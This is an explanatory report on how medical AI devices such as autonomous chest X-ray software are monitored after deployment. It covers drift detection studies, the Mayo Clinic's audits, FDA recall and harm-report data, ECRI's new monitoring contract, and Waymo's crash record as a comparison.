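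For example, design reviews and simulation might make an assessor 90% confident that a driverless car causes no more than one death per billion miles. The assessor doesn't say how dangerous the car might be otherwise, so the method assigns the other 10% to a car just slightly worse than a human driver, the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. Each mile without a death is slightly more likely with the safe car than with the unsafe one. After about 75 million such miles, the assessor can be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, compared with 275 million without the earlier evidence.

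After a single death, the assessor would need far more miles, about 317 million even if the safe car's rate is taken to be exactly one death per billion miles. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also found that each failure greatly increases the testing required. They dropped the assumption that test cases are independent, which is often doubtful. For example, 1,000 X-rays from one ward and one machine are not 1,000 separate tests. Without that assumption, an assessor who starts with too little confidence can become less confident after a long run without failures. Roughly, this is because such a run also fits a system whose failures come in clusters, the first of which may not have occurred yet.

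*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that naive attempts to assess road data conservatively can give results that are too optimistic. It also warns against basing any safety claim on an extrapolated trend in how often human drivers take over from the car.

The method's estimate of a system's safety also holds only if the system and its surroundings stay the same. If the roads change after 75 million clean miles, the method still counts all of those miles, even though they no longer justify the same confidence. Someone has to detect the change in another way and decide how many of the miles still count.

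### Which failures field data can reveal in time

Field data work well for detecting errors that are common, quickly confirmed and individually mild, such as unnecessary referrals or rejected images. They also work for detecting changes in doctors' habits. If the share of smokers who get a CT scan after a normal X-ray falls from 60% to 50%, detecting the fall with the same test takes about 150 patients, or three months of data at a hospital that sees 600 such patients a year. Counting the cancers that doctors missed as a result would take far longer.

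Missed findings on X-rays are a harder case. To detect a doubling of the miss rate after about 20 extra misses instead of 160, radiologists would have to re-read 40% of the images that the software clears, and the hospital would lose much of the saving it bought the software for. It could re-read that many for a few weeks after each known change and then return to 5%. For deaths, and for overdoses that could kill, even complete data come too late, because eight extra deaths before an alarm is unacceptable. Protecting patients from these requires limits built into the system, or indicators that change before anyone is hurt.

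Continuous auditing detects problems more slowly than its supporters tend to suggest, so makers who prefer a fixed device lose less than it seems by checking it once a year. But a yearly check needs the same thousands of re-readings, and a maker that re-reads 200 images each spring learns very little about rare misses. Slow detection also makes it harder to justify accepting weaker evidence before sale in return for monitoring afterwards. With 10 audits a day, a maker that updates its software every three months would often replace a bad version before the chart had detected it, and would then start counting again.

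The dynamic safety case gains most, because a single image from an unlisted detector is enough to show that an assumption has failed, without waiting for eight extra misses. It gains less when the assumption is about a rare error, and each added indicator produces its own false alarms. Of the four approaches, only runtime limits can prevent the first injury, but they don't help with a missed tumour. For missed tumours, the hospital has to count misses, which is slow, and meanwhile learn what it can from the detectors, the wards and the doctors.

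## What monitoring of deployed systems has found

Hospitals have monitored some medical AI in use, and researchers have run other systems on past patients' data to see what monitoring would have detected. They have found many problems with new scanners, broken connections and new kinds of patients, but have seldom measured whether the AI's diagnoses became less accurate. The published evidence is too limited to show whether accuracy usually holds steady or too few people check it to notice a decline.

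### Accuracy at new hospitals and in new conditions

The best-known disappointing result came in 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues reported a test of a program from Epic, a US medical-records company. The program warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tested it on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert during 18% of all stays.

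The program may have been this weak in Michigan from the first day, so the study doesn't show that it had declined. The hospital switched it off in April 2020, when the first COVID-19 patients set off too many false alerts. Staff noticed the false alerts within weeks, but counting the missed cases took a research project.

The pandemic also let researchers test monitors against a large and sudden change in patients. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, ran a model for detecting 14 findings in chest X-rays on 239,235 images that a Canadian hospital group had taken between 2016 and 2020. They tracked both the model's average AUC and the results of a drift test that needs no diagnoses. The test reduces each image to a few hundred numbers, combines them with the model's 14 outputs, and calculates whether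 500 recent images differ from 500 earlier ones by more than chance would explain.

When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the AUC hardly changed. The drift test raised an alarm, but late, and it also detected the end of the first wave.

Accuracy tracking did not necessarily fail here. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUC could not reflect missed cases of it, and the model may have detected the other findings as well as before. A hospital that lets software clear normal X-rays would still want the alarm because, as Kore and colleagues warn, such software may label an X-ray showing an unfamiliar disease as normal. The experiment was also limited because its "correct" answers came from a program that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could have hidden a change in accuracy. It also replayed stored images, so no patients depended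 on the result.

The researchers then changed the mix of patients artificially. With samples of 500 images, the drift test never gave a significant result, even when images of men only filled half of the recent sample. With 4,000 images, it gave one once men-only images made up 40% of the sample. A hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year needs about ten weeks to collect 4,000. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, which is worrying for chest X-rays because most of the hospital group's patients were over 65.

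Drift tests can still show when an audit's sample is out of date. Suppose the chest X-ray software gets 0.2% of its "normal" reports wrong for outpatients and 2% for inpatients. Auditors re-read 90 outpatient images for every 10 inpatient images, because that was the mix when they started, and find an error rate of about 0.38%. If the mix later reverses, the true rate rises to 1.82%, but auditors who keep to the old proportions will still find about 0.38%. A monitor that tracks the patient mix would detect the change, so the auditors could adjust their sample.

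A drift alarm does not by itself show that patients are at risk. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, using two public chest X-ray models. Each model is a neural network that turns an image into a long list of internal numbers, which its last layer turns into a score for each disease. The researchers made six changes to the internal numbers that left every score the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor of the scores never did.

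The researchers also altered 2,000 X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring, rotating or brightening them. The monitor of internal numbers raised an alarm for 97% of these changes and the monitor of scores for 52%. The shift in the average predicted probability was the most useful signal for estimating how much a change had damaged the accuracy of the models' probabilities. The internal numbers were no better for this than assuming average damage every time. But they were best for predicting a fall in AUC, so the choice of monitor depends on which kind of damage a hospital is worried about.

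Badea and colleagues used simulated changes, and both models fell short of the minimum accuracy the researchers had set, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial product. The six harmless changes are better evidence, because their effect follows from algebra and does not depend on how good the model is. A hospital that stopped automatic reporting at every alarm from an internal monitor would probably stop it fairly often when nothing was wrong, which is another reason to use such alarms only to trigger extra re-reading, as Cao does.

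### The Mayo Clinic's 17 algorithms

Detailed accounts of monitoring in a working hospital are rare. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives one from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group whose radiology department uses 17 algorithms that it built itself. The algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week, and most outline organs on scans, measure them or clean up images. A team at the clinic began monitoring the algorithms seriously in spring 2024.

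The simplest monitor, a weekly count of how often each algorithm ran, was also the most productive. Two counts fell to zero. In one case, scanner staff had changed the text label on a type of brain scan, so the hospital's software no longer recognised those scans and stopped sending them to the algorithm. In the other, a change in the computer system had cut off an algorithm that outlines the prostate, and the team retired it because the hospital already had a substitute. Before 2024, the team often learned of such faults from radiologists waiting for results.

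Counting runs works less well for algorithms that hospitals rarely use. The two algorithms that stopped had normally run about 30 times a week, so a week with no runs could hardly be chance. Another of the 17 algorithms runs about three times a week. If its runs are independent, about one week in 20 will have no runs even when nothing is wrong.

An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck began to fail more often during 2024. Specialists finished a case in a median of 19 minutes when it worked, compared with 44 minutes when they had to start from scratch. They reported many of the failures, but each looked like a separate case, and the running average failure rate stayed below 5%. The team saw the pattern only at the annual review, when it traced many of the failures to the large images and thin slices produced by a new type of CT scanner. The team blocked those images from the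 algorithm and began to develop a new version.

This is good evidence that monitoring can find changes in a system's surroundings, but much weaker evidence that it can find wrong diagnoses. Cook and colleagues distinguish technical failures, in which the algorithm produces no result, from algorithmic failures, in which it produces an unusable one, such as an outline in the wrong place. Computers can count technical failures, but the team relies on people who check or correct the results to find algorithmic ones. All 17 algorithms have such people. The chest X-ray software has none, so a hospital using it could copy the run counts and scanner alerts but would need another source of corrections.

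### Recalls and reports of harm

Regulators' records cover far more products than any one hospital's. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a JAMA Health Forum study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The study found 182 recalls of 60 devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

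The number of early recalls suggests that many of the faults were present at launch and that better testing might have caught them, which supports the case for fixed devices. But the FDA had authorised many of the 950 devices only recently, so they had not been on sale long enough to have late recalls. A recall also requires somebody to find the problem, so the 890 devices without one include some that work well and perhaps some that nobody has checked.

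The reports of harm that manufacturers and hospitals must file by law go into a separate FDA database called MAUDE. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues published a study of its reports on about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the system is insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. The American Hospital Association raised a similar concern in its December 2025 letter to the FDA, which said the reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for a device whose accuracy is declining.

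A database of this kind misses a gradual decline in performance. Suppose 100 hospitals use the X-ray software, each with 1,000 abnormal X-rays a year, and its sensitivity falls from 97.8% to 95%. Missed findings rise from 2,200 a year to 5,000. If staff report one miss in 500, the database receives about 10 reports a year instead of 4. No single report can show the rise, and the reports do not include how many images the software has read, so an analyst could not tell whether the software had got worse, more hospitals had bought it, or a news story had prompted people to report.

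The hospital association suggests adding fields to the form for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it now serves. These fields would help only if someone had already measured both. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, found little systematic assessment of radiology AI after sale. The existing studies came more from academic interest than from regulators' demands.

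Most devices also have little to compare later results with. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Zhang and colleagues reported prospective testing for 28% of devices. Their figure is much higher, probably because makers run many tests that they don't publicly register. With either figure, a hospital would usually find no original trial to compare its patients' outcomes with.

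### What safety staff have noticed

In August 2026, ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors and published the results of a small survey (ECRI, 2026). Of 124 respondents, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

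These figures don't show how often AI makes mistakes, because nobody counted how many outputs the respondents had seen, and "wrong" meant wrong in their opinion. Nine per cent of 124 is about 11 people. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could lie anywhere between 5% and 15%, and people who have had trouble with AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Few of the tools they encountered most often resemble a device that reads X-rays. Programs that write up a consultation from a recording were the most common, encountered by 37%, followed by chatbots and decision support built into patient records, at 31% each.

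The 35% who were unsure are more informative. Most respondents were in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, so if anyone in a hospital knew of errors by its AI, they should have. ECRI also points out that no central body in US healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong answers or how often those answers reach patients. (ECRI was asking hospitals to send it more reports, so it had an interest in showing the gap, but the hospital association and Babic's team describe the same one.)

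### When the usual audit disappears

Radiology departments have long found their own mistakes by rereading old images. A radiologist may look at an image again to compare it with a new scan, or because a surgeon has found something the report did not mention. If the second reading differs from the first, the department records and reviews the discrepancy. Over a year, the discrepancies give a rough idea of how often each radiologist makes mistakes and on what.

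The method needs two human readings, and when the software clears an X-ray, no person has done the first. Radiologists will still see some of these images later, but mostly those of patients who came back, who are not typical of the patients the software cleared. Nash and colleagues therefore propose the random re-reading described earlier. They also want local and national systems for collecting errors, to find patterns that no single hospital would see.

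Some of their other proposals, made for different reasons, could supply more second readings with little extra work. In their design, a doctor who doubts a "normal" report can ask a radiologist to look at the image. A sudden rise in such requests from one ward would be worth investigating. Trainee radiologists need practice with normal images, and could get it by re-reporting ones that the software has cleared. Since UK data-protection law may let patients refuse a fully automated decision, radiologists would still read some patients' X-rays. The hospital could run the software on these in the background and compare its results with the radiologists' reports.

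None of these groups can replace a random sample, because doctors will query the reports that look odd to them, trainees miss more than consultants do, and patients who opt out may differ from those who don't. But a hospital that re-reads 10 random images a day could also get early hints from all three groups.

Requiring a human to review an AI's output does not guarantee a useful second reading. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gives the example of a clinician who must look at each AI-read X-ray before the report goes out. A brief glance satisfies the rule, but the hospital does not know how many serious errors it catches. If the software misses 22 abnormal images in 1,000, a careful reviewer who catches 90% of them lets about two through, while a hurried one who catches 30% lets through about 15. Schabacker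 wants hospitals to specify what the reviewer must check and then audit whether the check works.

### What radiologists recommend and what hospitals do

Radiologists' professional bodies broadly agree that hospitals and makers should monitor AI. Five of them, from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They advise testing an AI model on the local population before use and then watching for drift in its accuracy. They consider monitoring more necessary when a system acts autonomously or keeps learning. They also warn that people defer to AI more when they are tired or short of colleagues, as staff are in many of the departments that most want the software.

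The European Society of Radiology has since gone into more detail. Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025), in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, put 13 draft recommendations to a panel of 14 experts, who accepted 12 of them after two rounds of voting. Among other things, the panel wants:

- the maker to provide a monitoring platform on the day the device goes into use, and to show on it how accurate the device was in the original tests, with the margin of error
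- hospitals to collect the data through dedicated staff and partly automated systems, instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer it
- the maker to review the data every 6 to 12 months and present the results to its users
- every hospital that uses a device to have access to the combined results from all of them
- common technical standards, so that a hospital can monitor products from several makers in one place

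These recommendations are the opinions of a small group, and nobody has yet tested whether hospitals that follow them find problems sooner. The recommendations also leave out how many images to check, although access to combined results would help smaller hospitals reach the numbers they need.

Cuocolo and colleagues report that some manufacturers still rely on doctors to volunteer performance data, and say the EU's surveillance duties are clear in principle but not carried out. In an earlier survey by the society, only 29% of radiologists who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the rules on devices and surveillance. Luis and colleagues describe current monitoring as often manual and reactive, consisting of informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

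In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. A hospital could answer yes after a single check, so the share that kept checking was probably lower.

Monitoring needs relatively little of radiologists' time, but its other requirements are harder to meet. If radiologists at a group of hospitals re-read 10 of the 200 X-rays that the software clears each day, at two minutes each, they spend 20 minutes a day, or about 120 hours a year. That uses 5% of the reading time the software saved. The Mayo Clinic's monitoring also relies on an in-house software platform, computer staff who receive automatic alerts, specialists who correct the algorithms' outlines, people who can write statistical programs, and a team that reviews every algorithm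 once a year. A rural hospital with one visiting radiologist has none of these.

Autonomous X-ray software is most useful to hospitals that lack radiologists, but these hospitals are also the least able to check it. If they are to use it safely, someone else will probably have to do most of the monitoring. The maker is the obvious candidate because it has the legal duty and can spread the cost over all its customers. However, it doesn't have the diagnoses, and it has a commercial reason to interpret ambiguous results in its own favor.

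The law could also require each hospital to take part. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an interview study, suggests the US Mammography Quality Standards Act as a model. Under the Act, inspectors regularly review breast-screening clinics' equipment, staff, image quality and working practices. Clinics of every size comply, which suggests that compulsory quality control is feasible when the rules are specific.

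### The FDA's contract with ECRI

ECRI (2026), an independent organization, announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. Schabacker had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier. Health Data Management reported that he said ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop the method, but did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals.

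Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will recruit hospitals to an advisory group until March 2027. ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish evaluation reports and interactive dashboards. The results are therefore unlikely to appear before 2028, and the contract gives nobody new powers to act on them.

The closest precedent is Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring medicines through health records. Hillis and colleagues say that such evidence, together with trials after approval, has revealed many safety problems and led to some drugs being withdrawn. They also note that regulators have approved some drugs early on condition that the makers complete further trials, many of which were never finished or failed to confirm a benefit. That record is a reason for caution about having the FDA accept less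 evidence before sale in return for more afterwards.

ECRI's system could collect enough missed findings to reveal an increase, which no hospital can do alone. How well it works will depend on choices that ECRI has not yet made public. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so the hospitals will have to choose which to follow. The hospitals that volunteer may well be large ones with good data and few of the problems that smaller hospitals have. Above all, somebody has to supply correct diagnoses. If the hospitals send only run counts, error messages and complaints, the dashboards will show the kind of fault the Mayo Clinic found but not the kind that worries Nash and colleagues.

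Monitoring results from abroad may not help much, because manufacturers sell the same model as different devices. In 2024, Hillis and colleagues compared three chest X-ray products whose European versions detected 124, 10 and 15 findings. The FDA had cleared the same products for 5, 2 and 1 findings, respectively. If a European hospital discovered that one of them had become worse at detecting broken ribs, a US regulator would have no authorised claim to compare that result with.

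The FDA is also paying for research into cheaper ways to get correct answers. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a contract to develop a "jury" of language models that would evaluate AI-written radiology reports, using a million examinations. If the jury proves reliable, a hospital could check every report instead of 5% of them, and would find a decline in performance many times sooner. But a jury that compares the AI's report with a radiologist's would not work when no radiologist has read the image. The jury, like any second AI reader, may also make the same mistakes as the model it judges.

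### Waymo's good average

Companies that run driverless taxis have much better data than hospitals, and their experience shows what good data can and cannot do. Waymo, the largest such company in the United States, analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is strong evidence, because people notice and report injury crashes, and there are enough of them to count. (It is weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over that distance.)

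On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

Both findings can be true. The 82% figure covers every mile on every kind of road, and nobody had crashed in the closure, so the incident would not have changed it. Even if driving into closures had caused injuries, the figure would have changed little. For illustration, if human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles, compared with about 194 for Waymo. Another 20 crashes from driving into closures would have raised Waymo's total to 214, which is still 80% fewer.

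A safety case for the cars would contain a central claim about overall risk and many narrower ones, including a claim that the cars recognise closed roads and stay out of them, which proved false. A low crash rate does not offset that failure, because the cars had probably met few freeway closures, and a car that drives among construction workers could kill several people in its first crash there. A suitable indicator would count entries into closed roads, whether or not anyone was hurt, and even one would be reason to investigate.

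The state withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways, where the safety claim had failed, and the company's cars went on giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A hospital would need to know which patients its X-ray software was making errors on to restrict it as precisely. Those errors are harder to spot than a car in the wrong place, which the highway patrol could see, because a wrong "normal" report looks like a correct one until somebody reads the image again.
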